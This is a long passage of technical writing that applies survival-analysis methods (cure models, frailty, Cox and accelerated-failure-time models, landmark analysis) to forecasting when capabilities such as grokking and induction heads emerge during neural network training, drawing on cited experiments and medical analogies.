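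Sparse testing can also create a plateau. Putter and Andersen note that when doctors examine patients less often late in a trial, a period without examinations can look like a period without relapses. The same could happen if researchers test every checkpoint early in training but only a few near the end. The horizon in any follow-up test should be the last checkpoint tested.

Putter and Andersen recommend avoiding cure models in most medical research and estimating the probability of each outcome over the period observed. This is good advice for seed experiments with a fixed budget, since estimating the share of runs that cross by C requires no assumption about π. It doesn't help a developer whose next run will be longer than any so far, who needs a forecast beyond C. That forecast should include at least one scenario in which the unfinished runs cross late and one in which they never cross.

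### Clusters of success and failure

Zhao and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence that runs of the same recipe can split into successes and failures. Besides the language-model experiment described earlier, they trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. For addition, the models learned from sums of up to 35 digits and had to add 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. For counting, they learned from sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60, with 250 seeds at each size.

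At many sizes, the accuracies formed one cluster near zero and another much higher. As the addition models grew, the most common accuracy jumped abruptly, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size could see either a sudden emergence or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. On the counting task, making the models wider lowered the average accuracy over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

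The clusters persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. In the language-model experiment, where the 80 copies came from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the split depended on the training data. The researchers mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Share of MMLU in the training data | Result across 80 runs |
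|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around or above 25% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. A model near 0% wasn't producing valid answers, so the gap between the clusters mostly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format. Learning the format is a real skill, but a much more modest one than answering academic questions.

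With 10% MMLU data, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached about 25% or more in every run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's size. However, they also trained it for five epochs and the smaller model for only two, so some of the smaller model's failures may have been late runs that would have crossed with more training.

No run succeeded below a certain size. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. One-layer counting models failed on long sequences at every width, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they trained on. Zhao and colleagues call the size at which successes first appear the minimum capacity for the task. This can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

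A minimum capacity is the strongest reason to expect π = 1, because a network that can't represent the solution will never find it. The failures alone don't establish this. With no successes in 250 runs, the 95% upper limit on the share that cross by the horizon is about 1.2%, and the counting runs lasted at most 10,000 steps, so they can't rule out later crossings. A proof that one layer can't carry out the required procedure would establish π = 1 without longer runs.

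Above the minimum capacity, the clusters don't distinguish late runs from runs that will never cross. Zhao and colleagues scored their models at the end of training, so each result shows whether a run had crossed by then, and the share of failures estimates only S(C).

We should also expect separate clusters if every run eventually crosses, as long as each crossing is fast. Suppose the hazard is 1% per thousand steps and a run takes a thousand steps to go from failure to success. At any moment, no more than about 1% of runs are partway through. The rest are in one of the two clusters, and the runs that haven't crossed can be far from success on any metric, including a continuous one, until shortly before they do. The clusters are therefore good evidence that learning is abrupt, but weak evidence that the remaining runs will never cross.

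Whether the remaining runs are late or will never cross affects how we interpret differences between model sizes. Suppose 20% of small models and 80% of large ones cross by the same horizon. If every run would eventually cross and the hazards are constant, large models cross at about seven times the rate of small ones, and doubling the training would raise the shares to 36% and 96%. If every run that can cross has already done so, a larger share of large models can cross, and doubling the training would change neither share. A few longer runs of the small model would distinguish between these explanations far better than hundreds more at the original length.

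Some runs in Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment are more plausible candidates for permanent failure. They trained transformers for 600,000 steps to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. On sentences where the rules differ, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A model at 0% consistently applies the wrong rule, and because no training question contradicts that rule, training puts little pressure on it to change. Testing checkpoints saved during training would show whether any run ever switched rules.

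### A weight-decay sweep that a shorter budget would have cut in half

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, shows how easily a slow setting can pass for an impossible one. In one experiment, Yang trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 at six levels of weight decay, with three seeds each, for up to 200,000 steps. A run crossed when its test accuracy exceeded 50%. All 18 runs did, but at very different times. The last column below shows what a 50,000-step budget would have recorded, judging by Yang's means and standard deviations:

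| Weight decay | Mean crossing step | Crossed by 200,000 | Crossed by 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 3 of 3 | almost certainly 0 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0 | none observed | not run that long | 0 of 3 |

With the shorter budget, all three seeds would have succeeded at a weight decay of 0.3 and failed at 0.2, because the typical emergence time passes 50,000 steps between those values. The sweep would have appeared to show a sharp boundary for grokking, and since the seeds would have agreed at every level, little in the results would have suggested otherwise.

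A longer budget only moves such a boundary. Yang finds that emergence time is roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23. By that formula, the mean passes 200,000 steps at a weight decay of about 0.08 and reaches about 355,000 at 0.05, where most runs would have counted as failures even under Yang's budget. These figures extrapolate the formula below 0.1, but they show why a published boundary should always be reported with its step budget. The boundary in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* may partly reflect its 150,000-step budget. Near that boundary, the configuration with the most variable grokking times had a weight decay of 0.1. Yang's runs took about 147,000 steps at that weight decay, although the two setups differ.

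Yang labels the runs without weight decay "never", but they stopped at 50,000 steps, a quarter of the limit for the other runs. The runs with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.2 hadn't crossed by then either. Yang's theory predicts that the wait grows without limit as weight decay approaches zero, and a measurement inside the networks also gives some support for the label. It compares how scattered the model's internal vectors are within each answer with how far apart the answers are. At grokking, this measure fell from about 10^6.7 to 10^2.4, whereas without weight decay it rose to around 10^8. Those runs were apparently moving away from the solution, which is better evidence of permanent failure than not crossing in 50,000 steps. It would be useful to check whether the slow runs at 0.1 showed a similar rise before they crossed.

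## What sets the emergence rate: chance, scale and training settings

In Yang's sweep, varying weight decay changed the average crossing step by a factor of about 16. In the ten runs that Ootani plotted, changing only the seed could more than double the wait. How much of the wait is due to chance depends on what the network is doing while its score is flat, and there are two main accounts of that.

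In noise-driven escape, the network is stuck in a stable but inferior solution. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the updates are noisy, and eventually an unusual series of batches pushes the network out. Escape is about equally likely at any moment, so the hazard is roughly constant once a run is on the plateau. In hidden progress, something inside the network improves steadily without affecting the score. The hazard starts near zero and rises steeply as that improvement nears completion, and the initial weights largely determine the emergence time T.

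The two accounts predict different data:

| | Noise-driven escape | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the wait | about 100% of the mean | can be far smaller |
| Runs that cross in the first tenth of the median wait | 7% | almost none |
| Starting ten runs and keeping the first to cross | cuts the average wait to a tenth | helps much less |
| Copies of one run, made on the plateau | spread as widely as separate runs | cross close together |

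The escape figures follow from a constant hazard. With ten runs, for example, the hazard of the first crossing is ten times that of a single run, so the average wait for it is a tenth as long.

### Noise-driven escape from a deliberate trap

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, built a network to study escape directly. It has 170 weights, only multiplies matrices, and has two patterns to learn. They first trained it with a penalty on large weights just strong enough that it kept only one pattern. Then they reduced the penalty so that learning both patterns would give the lowest loss. The one-pattern solution stayed stable because the weights could leave it only by passing through a region of higher loss.

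The trapped network stayed at one pattern for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second. It learned both in about 10 epochs when it started from ordinary random weights.

Ersoy and Wiesner borrow a law from chemistry, where molecules cross an energy barrier sooner at higher temperatures. For a mean escape time τ, it states

log τ = log τ₀ + ΔE / T_eff, with T_eff proportional to learning rate / batch size

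Here ΔE is the height of the barrier, and the effective temperature T_eff measures the noise in the updates, which increases with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. The logarithm of the escape time should therefore be linear in batch size divided by learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner measured mean escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, and a straight line fitted them with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit.

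The fit is impressive but supports less than the paper's title claims. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the sweep tested only the learning-rate half of the ratio. The paper reports only average escape times, which don't reveal whether the hazard was constant. Plotting log S(t) from the 250 individual times could settle that, because the plot would be a straight line if the hazard were constant. The fitted barrier of 0.15 is also about 50 times the 0.003 calculated for the easiest way out, a difference the paper attributes to the large number of directions in which the weights can move. The biggest limitation is that the trap was set on purpose and a random start avoided it. Noise can produce a grokking-like wait, but ordinary runs may never enter such a trap.

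### Hidden progress on sparse parities

The classic evidence for the other account comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities. The input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is even or odd. Finding only some of the positions doesn't help, since a guess based on two of three is no better than chance. It seems that a network could solve this problem only by luck.

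If the hazard were constant, about 67,000 of a million runs would succeed in the first tenth of the median time. In a million random trials, Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start, although some runs took far longer than the median. When they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with different random batches, the learning curves stayed close together, so most of the variation in waiting time came from the initial weights.

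Their explanation is that, from the first training step, the gradient averaged over all possible inputs differs slightly between the secret positions and the others. Training keeps amplifying this difference, but accuracy barely moves until the secret positions dominate. For an idealized network, they proved that the error stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before convergence, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the problem grows.

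Amplification also explains why no run finishes early. Suppose the overlap between the weights and the solution grows exponentially at rate ω, as *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) derives for one family of networks. If it starts at ρ₀ and the capability appears at ρ*, then

T = log(ρ*/ρ₀) / ω

If the overlap doubles every 1,000 steps, it takes about 9,000 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.5. A seed with half the initial overlap needs only 1,000 more steps. To reach 0.5 in 900 steps, a seed would have to start with about 270 times the usual overlap.

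### When noise prolongs the wait

In the selector task, Sahasrabudhe found that raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which makes training noisier, lengthened the wait from 2,100 steps to 7,550. If escape depended on noise, the wait should have shortened. Measurements of the loss surface suggest why it didn't. The network was on a saddle, which already has a downhill direction, so it had no barrier to cross. That direction was hundreds of times shallower than the steepest curvature, and Sahasrabudhe argues that noise made it harder to follow.

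Most of these results come from one seed per setting, and waits on this task vary widely between seeds, so a 3.6-fold difference between two single runs could be partly luck. However, the wait did increase at each higher learning rate.

Stronger evidence comes from training that uses every example in every step, which has no batch noise. Kataria trained all the networks in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* this way, and most of them grokked. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* also used full batches, and all 25 of its two-layer baseline runs crossed, with crossing times that had a standard deviation of 29% of the mean. Random batches can't explain that spread, which must come mainly from the initial weights and from which examples were in the training set. Grokking therefore doesn't require noise-driven escape, though such escape may still matter elsewhere.

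### Copying a run partway through

The cleanest way to separate the accounts is to copy a run on the plateau and change only the order of the data from then on. The copies must include the optimizer's internal state as well as the weights. With several copies of each of several runs, the variance of the waiting time divides into two parts:

Var(T) = variance of the runs' averages + average variance among copies of the same run

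The first part measures what the network had already settled by the time of copying, and the second measures the luck still to come.

Suppose copies made at step 10,000 take another 20,000 steps on average to cross the threshold. If every run has the same constant hazard, this average is the same for every run, and the crossing times of copies of any one run have a standard deviation of about 20,000 steps. New copies made at step 20,000, from runs that still haven't crossed, would also take another 20,000 steps on average. If hidden progress is responsible, copies of the same run cross at nearly the same time, and those made at step 20,000 take only about 10,000 more steps.

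Barak and colleagues did a version of this from step zero. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) used continuations from later points to find when a run could no longer switch between competing solutions, and showed that stronger noise delayed that moment. Lin and Wang showed, by varying weight decay, that thousands of copies per run are feasible on small tasks. But many copies of only three or four runs, as in most of Li's experiments, would give a poor estimate of the first part of the variance.

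The result of a copying experiment on a very small network fits neither account. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-unit network on one task, then on another that requires the units to differ. The first task makes the units nearly identical. They can separate only when training happens to draw an input that activates only one of them, and such inputs become rarer as weight decay pulls the units closer.

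Of 64 networks given the longest first stage, all learned the second task when trained with exact gradients, but only seven did when trained with random batches of 16.

The hazard here falls within a single run. Let b be the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and δ the initial angle between the units, and measure time as steps multiplied by the learning rate. If each useful input triggers recovery, the expected number of useful inputs gives the cumulative hazard:

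H(t) = (bδ / πηλ) × (1 − exp(−λt))

H never exceeds bδ/πηλ, however long training lasts, so a share exp(−bδ/πηλ) of the copies never recovers. In one setting, this formula predicts that 6% of copies will recover with a batch size of 1 and 98% with a batch size of 64. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues observed 8% and 94%, using 64 data streams for each batch size. In five longer tests, no copy recovered after time 112, although training continued to 450. Without weight decay in the second stage, copies kept recovering.

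The mixture cure model described earlier assumes that some runs are incapable from the start. In this network, identical copies succeed or fail only because of the data they draw, so some runs can fail even when all of them start out the same.

### Initial weights and data order in language models

Nobody appears to have published a plateau-copying experiment on emergence times in language models. Some of the 160-million-parameter Pythia runs were designed to vary only the initial weights or only the data order, which would allow a cruder comparison. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study which kinds of text influence the model at each stage, and found slightly more variation from data order than from initial weights.

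However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the original runs meant to vary only the initial weights actually have the same initial weights and data order. If so, comparing them would make initialization look unimportant whatever its true effect. Anyone using these runs to study emergence times should first compare their weights at step 0.

Other evidence on data order is indirect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initial weights and data order had about equal influence on accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but it measured final accuracy, not timing. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes the entire grokking delay in its experiment to data order, but it compared random shuffling with a deliberately structured order, so it doesn't show how much the delay varies from one random shuffle to another.

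### Frailty

A frailty is an unobserved property of a run or group of runs that raises or lowers its hazard. The initial overlap in the parity example is a frailty if nobody measures it. Runs that share initial weights or a train/test split can also share a frailty, and treating them as independent would then overstate the evidence.

Frailty makes it hard to read a run's hazard from pooled data. Suppose half the seeds have a constant hazard of 0.10 per thousand steps and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.01:

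| Step | Fast runs as a share of those still waiting | Pooled hazard per thousand steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 29% | 0.036 |
| 30,000 | 6% | 0.016 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 0.011 |

The pooled hazard falls by 80%, although no run's own hazard ever changes. The fast runs cross first and leave the slow ones behind. For any mixture of constant hazards, differentiating the pooled hazard gives

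dh/dt = −(variance of the hazards among runs still waiting)

so the pooled hazard falls for as long as the remaining runs differ.

A falling pooled hazard can therefore mean that the runs differ, or that each run's own chances are declining, as in the two-unit network. With one crossing per run and no other measurements, the survival curve can't show which is happening. The cause matters because restarting with a new seed helps if the current run is probably a slow one, but the settings may need to change if every run's chances decline. Copying a run on the plateau can help separate the two explanations, since the copies provide several waiting times for the same frailty.

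### The Cox model

Regression models estimate how settings such as weight decay affect the wait while still using the runs that never crossed. The Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard h₀(t), of any shape, by a factor that depends on a setting x:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Let x be 1 for runs with a higher weight decay and 0 for baseline runs. If β is 0.69, the higher weight decay doubles the hazard at every step. Doubling the hazard squares the survival function, so when 50% of the baseline runs still lack the capability, only 25% of the runs with higher weight decay do.

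The model estimates β without specifying h₀. At each crossing, it calculates the probability that the crossing would belong to the run that actually crossed, given the runs still under observation:

exp(βxᵢ) / sum of exp(βxⱼ) over all runs j still waiting

It then chooses the β that makes the product of these probabilities as large as possible. Only the order of the crossings matters.

Data from training runs can violate the Cox model's assumptions in several ways. The most basic problem is that the model multiplies a baseline hazard, so a hazard of zero stays zero under every setting. If no baseline run can cross before step 5,000, the model implies that no run with another setting can either. But hidden progress produces an early period without crossings, and a good intervention shortens that period.

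The model also fails when every run with an intervention crosses before any run without it, because a larger β then always fits better and the estimate has no finite value. The two-layer comparison in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* is probably such a case, since the average crossing times of the Sphere+Fourier and baseline runs are very far apart relative to the spread between runs.

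Settings also change during training. If the learning rate rises and then decays, the survival model must include its value at each step. Coarse checkpoints hide the order of many crossings by making them appear simultaneous.

### The accelerated failure time model

The accelerated failure time (AFT) model multiplies the time instead of the hazard:

log T = μ + βx + σε, or equivalently S(t | x) = S₀(t / exp(βx))

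Here ε is random variation between runs and σ is its size. Let x be 1 for runs with twice the baseline learning rate. If β is −0.69, doubling the learning rate halves every emergence time. The AFT model suits interventions that stretch or compress the whole timescale, including any early period without crossings. A right-censored run contributes S(C | x) to the likelihood, as in the estimates without covariates.

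A pure stretch multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. Two comparisons from the same paper show why this needs checking. Both give a mean-time ratio of about 11, and every run crossed in both:

| Comparison | Slower group | Faster group | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, without and with rescaled internal vectors | 9,420 ± 1,656 | 820 ± 175 | 18% and 21% |
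| Two layers, baseline and Sphere+Fourier | 18,368 ± 5,303 | 1,608 ± 950 | 29% and 59% |

The first comparison is consistent with multiplying all emergence times by the same factor. In the second, the relative spread doubled, so Sphere+Fourier did more than rescale the times. A single time ratio would describe its average effect but predict the slowest runs poorly.

An AFT model can also fail if a setting affects only part of the wait. For example, weight decay might shorten the delay after a network fits its training data without changing how long the fitting takes. In that case, the wait should be measured from the end of fitting. An AFT model also needs a separate term for the fraction of runs in which the capability never emerges, because multiplying a finite emergence time by a finite factor can't make it infinite.

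The Weibull distribution satisfies both models, so it is useful for comparing them. If its shape parameter is k, the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), and halving every emergence time multiplies the hazard by 2^k. That factor is 2 when k = 1 and roughly 33,000 when k = 15, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8% of the mean. The time ratio is much easier to interpret than the hazard ratio when seeds cross at similar times.

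### Batch size, context size and induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how two settings change the timing of induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The researchers varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. For each run, they took the emergence point as the moment when the strongest head's score began its sharp rise. The number of updates U before that point followed

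U = e^13.26 × B^−0.37 × C^−0.62

This is the same kind of equation as the AFT model, but they fitted it by ordinary regression without censored runs. Each update processes B × C tokens, so multiplying by B × C gives the number of tokens N:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Changing the clock adds 1 to each exponent and reverses both effects:

| Change | Updates until induction heads | Tokens until induction heads |
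|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the context size | 35% fewer | 30% more |

A larger batch makes each update more useful, but by less than the increase in batch size, so the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. They would appear sooner in calendar time for a developer who adds hardware to keep the time per update constant, but later in the run for one with a fixed token budget. This reversal also causes a problem for the Cox model, because converting steps to tokens changes the order of crossings when batch sizes differ. In an AFT model, the conversion only adds the logarithm of the tokens per update to the log emergence time.

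The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both counts include B and C, which varied widely. Most settings had only one seed, although six settings repeated with three seeds gave similar times across seeds. With Pythia's batch and context sizes, the equation predicts about 400 steps, while van der Wal and colleagues place the change near step 1,000. At least some of that gap is probably because the equation dates the beginning of the rise.

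No induction heads formed within the one-billion-token budget when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter, and Aoyama and colleagues left those settings out of the timing analysis. They suspect that short contexts contain too few repeated word pairs. In a separate experiment on synthetic text, heads failed to form when repetition was too rare or too unreliable. The equation therefore applies only where induction heads appear within the budget, which depends on the data as well as context length.

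The batch-size effect also runs against noise-driven escape, which predicts that larger batches will make the wait exponentially longer at a fixed learning rate.

Among models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, size had no significant effect on when the heads began to form. This is slightly at odds with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models learn to copy sooner on average. Larger models may be quicker to turn the attention pattern into a correct answer, but neither study tested this.

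### Scaling laws for grokking

Changing model size doesn't always just lengthen or shorten the time to emergence. On division modulo 127, Song and Ye found that small models fail to fit the data, intermediate ones generalize as soon as they fit it, and larger ones grok. A single coefficient for size can't describe that sequence. In a later set of 190 runs across 19 widths, 157 had no measurable delay between fitting and generalizing. A model of log delay can't include those runs because zero has no logarithm, so time from the start of training is a better outcome to model in this case.

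Kataria's sweep gives the broadest set of effects for grokking. The fitted time to grok is proportional to the fraction of the data used for training to the power −2.04, learning rate to the power −0.50, and width to the power −0.27. Doubling the training fraction cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only 17%. Each step takes roughly four times as much compute at double the width, so the wider model still uses about 3.3 times as much before it groks. The fit probably underestimates these effects, as with weight decay, because it leaves out the runs that hadn't grokked.

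Seeds mattered much less than settings. Initialization accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variance in log grokking time, consistent with the typical 8% spread between seeds mentioned earlier. But in one fast configuration, the standard deviation was 68% among the four of five seeds that grokked, although the paper's text gives 18% as the maximum. The 1% to 2% figure depends on the sweep, in which the delay between memorizing and generalizing varied about a thousandfold. For a developer who has already fixed every setting, the seed may account for most of the remaining variation.

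Forecasts for new settings had much larger errors. Kataria removed every run at one level of a setting, refitted the model, and predicted the missing runs. Depending on the setting, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth were wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4.

Frailty probably affects the Weibull model that Kataria fitted to all 356 runs. Kataria interprets the model's shape parameter of 1.4 as a mildly increasing hazard. A Weibull distribution with that shape has a standard deviation of 72% of its mean, about nine times the typical spread between seeds. The extra spread must come mostly from differences between configurations that the model doesn't capture. Those differences flatten the pooled hazard, so the hazard within a typical configuration probably rises far more steeply, as hidden progress predicts.

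### A first-passage law for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict the wait from a quantity that changes steadily during it. They track V, the sum of the squared weights. After a network memorizes its training examples, weight decay shrinks V roughly exponentially, and the network groks at about the time V reaches a threshold V*. The delay is the time this takes:

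delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the value of V at memorization, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The constant κ, about 0.25, accounts for AdamW shrinking the weights more slowly than the simplest theory predicts. Doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay halves the delay, so this is an accelerated failure time (AFT) model with a physical explanation, provided time is measured from memorization.

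Truong and colleagues set κ and V* from one combination of settings, then predicted the delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. Those delays differed by a factor of up to 41, and the average prediction error was 17.7%. Delays vary by about 20% between seeds with identical settings, so a formula that ignores the seed could hardly do better. The error rose to 23.3% over 46 runs that included other architectures and problem sizes, and it was 67% for the smallest problem, arithmetic modulo 53.

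The results of a direct intervention were also consistent with the law. When Truong and colleagues froze V or removed weight decay at the moment of memorization, none of the six runs grokked, while all three unmodified runs did. That difference would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

Another of their interventions fits the law less well. They multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorization, which cuts V by 19%. At their main setting, a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the formula implies that grokking should come about 420 steps sooner. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 later. Three pairs of runs are too few to reject the law, but the size of the weights is probably not the only thing that has to change. Truong and colleagues also found that the weights had to turn about 47 degrees from their direction at memorization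 before the network grokked, and shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change that direction.

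## Updating the forecast while a run is in progress

Before a new run starts, a survival curve from earlier runs gives a forecast of when the capability will emerge. The forecast should be updated after each checkpoint that fails the capability test, because each failure rules out some of the early emergence times. Measurements of the model's internals can narrow the forecast further if they differ between runs that are about to gain the capability and runs that aren't.

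### What it means that a run has not crossed yet

For a run that hasn't crossed by step t, the probability that it still won't have crossed s steps later is its conditional survival:

S(t + s) / S(t) = exp(−(H(t + s) − H(t)))

Doctors use this quantity for patients who have already survived for some time. *Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy* explains that it can be estimated by dividing the height of a Kaplan–Meier curve at the later time by its height at the earlier time. In the constructed ten-run example, S was 0.7 at step 60,000 and 0.35 at step 110,000. A run that had not crossed by step 60,000 therefore had a 50% chance of crossing in the next 50,000 steps, compared with 30% for a new run in its first 50,000. The 50% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four runs.

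The longer a run goes without crossing, the more likely it is to cross soon if the hazard is rising, and the less likely if the hazard is falling. The table gives the calculated chance that a run that has not yet crossed will do so in the next 10,000 steps. In every row, half of the runs that can cross do so by step 50,000.

| Hazard | At step 0 | At step 50,000 | At step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
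| Constant | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Rising with the square of training time | 0.6% | 40% | 84% |
| Falling with the square root of training time | 27% | 6% | 5% |
| Rising with the square, but 20% of runs never cross | 0.4% | 26% | 1% |

In the last row, nearly all the runs that have not crossed by step 100,000 belong to the non-emerging fraction. So as a run continues without crossing, a crossing at first looks close and later looks unlikely.

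Cancer patients show similar patterns. In *Conditional survival to assess prognosis in patients with chronic lymphocytic leukemia*, the chance of surviving another five years stayed between 72.5% and 74.9% from diagnosis to ten years later, which suggests a constant hazard. The hazard falls for lung cancer, where *Conditional survival of cancer patients* gives a five-year survival of 14% at diagnosis and 33% for those who survive the first year. In *Conditional survival in glioblastoma*, the chance of surviving another year was 51% at diagnosis, 41% a year later and 56% after two years. The hazard seems to rise and then fall, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

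Most of the grokking evidence suggests that the hazard rises over time within a single recipe, so a run that hasn't crossed the threshold by late in training will probably cross soon if it crosses at all. Pooling fast and slow recipes can reverse that conclusion, as the frailty example showed. Once a new run has gone longer without crossing than any earlier run did, the earlier runs provide no estimate of when it will cross.

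### Immortal time bias

Two runs that have both reached step 50,000 without crossing the threshold may differ greatly internally. Splitting finished runs by whether a precursor appeared before the crossing, then comparing their emergence times, gives a biased test of whether the precursor matters, even when it is unrelated to the capability.

Suppose an irrelevant signal and the crossing occur independently, each at a constant rate and after 50,000 steps on average. In half the runs, the crossing comes first, after an average of 25,000 steps. In the other half, the signal appears after an average of 25,000 steps and the crossing takes another 50,000 on average, for a total of 75,000. Comparing the two groups makes the irrelevant signal seem to triple the emergence time.

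A run can join the group with the signal only if it hasn't crossed the threshold before the signal appears. Statisticians call this wait immortal time, because in medicine a patient in the equivalent group can't have died during it. *A quasi-bridge to surgery approach for stage IV obstructive colon cancer* shows how large the effect can be. All 16 patients in a group defined partly by later treatment lived at least 90 days, compared with 6 of 15 who received only palliative care. The mistake is also common. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review of studies based on a national cancer database, in which nearly 40% of the studies at risk didn't adjust for immortal time.

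The bias usually makes a medical treatment look better than it is. In training runs, it makes a precursor look like a sign of a late crossing, so it can hide the fact that the precursor predicts an early one.

### Landmarks and changing measurements

Landmark analysis removes the bias by fixing a step in advance. Researchers drop the runs that crossed before this landmark, group the rest by whether the precursor had appeared by then, and measure the remaining wait from the landmark. A run whose precursor appears later stays in the group without it. *Cutaneous immune-related adverse events independently predict overall survival with a grade-dependent association* likewise keeps patients whose side effects began after its landmark in the group without side effects. In the example with the irrelevant signal, this method would correctly show both groups waiting another 50,000 steps on average.

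The method discards information because it ignores crossings before the landmark and precursors that appear after it. Few runs will have shown the precursor by an early landmark, but if the landmark is late, few runs are left that have not crossed. One remedy is to use several landmarks, as *Prognostic impact of severe neutropenia in colorectal cancer patients treated with TAS-102* does at 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. For a run in progress, each checkpoint can serve as a new landmark.

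The alternative is a Cox model with a time-varying covariate:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(βx(t))

Here x(t) is 0 until the precursor appears and 1 afterwards, so each run counts towards the group without the precursor until then. This uses all the data. *Statistical methods for elimination of guarantee-time bias in cohort studies* found in simulations that the two methods produced false positives at similar rates, and that landmark estimates had slightly larger errors.

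The time-varying model gives the current hazard, which is not enough for a forecast because the chance of crossing in the next 10,000 steps also depends on whether the precursor will appear during those steps. A landmark analysis avoids this problem because it measures what happened to earlier runs in the same state, including those whose precursor appeared later.

It is also possible to predict the measurement itself. In the first-passage law of Truong and colleagues, the sum of the squared weights shrinks at a known rate, so replacing its value at memorization with its current value gives the remaining wait at any step:

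remaining wait ≈ log(V_now / V*) / (2κηλ)

### Howe's forecasts for individual seeds

Howe provides the most complete test of forecasting from a precursor. The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same configuration but different seeds. The next token usually depended only on the current one, but some stretches of text repeated at varying distances, so learning induction improved prediction. A run crossed the threshold when its advantage at predicting repeated text reached 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold gain in probability, in two consecutive tests. All 30 runs crossed it between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

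The precursor was a previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head relies on this head to mark each token with the one before it. The alarm triggered when the strongest such head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

The alarm times ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the wait.

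A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. In the worst case it triggered 25 steps after the crossing, even though Howe had chosen its threshold with hindsight. The plan written before the experiment compared the two rules by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good. But a signal that only detects the crossing as it happens can also rank the runs perfectly, so the correlation means little without the lead. The gradual improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict the timing (rank correlation −0.03).

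No run had crossed by the landmark at step 5,500, so the step count alone could not distinguish runs that would cross sooner from those that would cross later. The precursor appeared 825 to 1,125 steps before crossing, so runs that had the precursor at that point should have crossed by about step 6,600, and runs without it only after about step 6,300.

However, the seeds didn't differ much to begin with. A constant forecast of step 6,525 would have been off by at most 875 steps in every run. The precursor narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to about 300.

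### The blind tests and the 0.84 rule

To get that range, Howe used split conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the forecast errors in one group of runs and checks it on another. Fifteen seeds gave intervals with a typical width of 300 steps, and these contained the crossing in all 15 of the remaining seeds. Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly, and trained new runs in configurations that had not been used to develop it.

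| Test | What was new | Crossings inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
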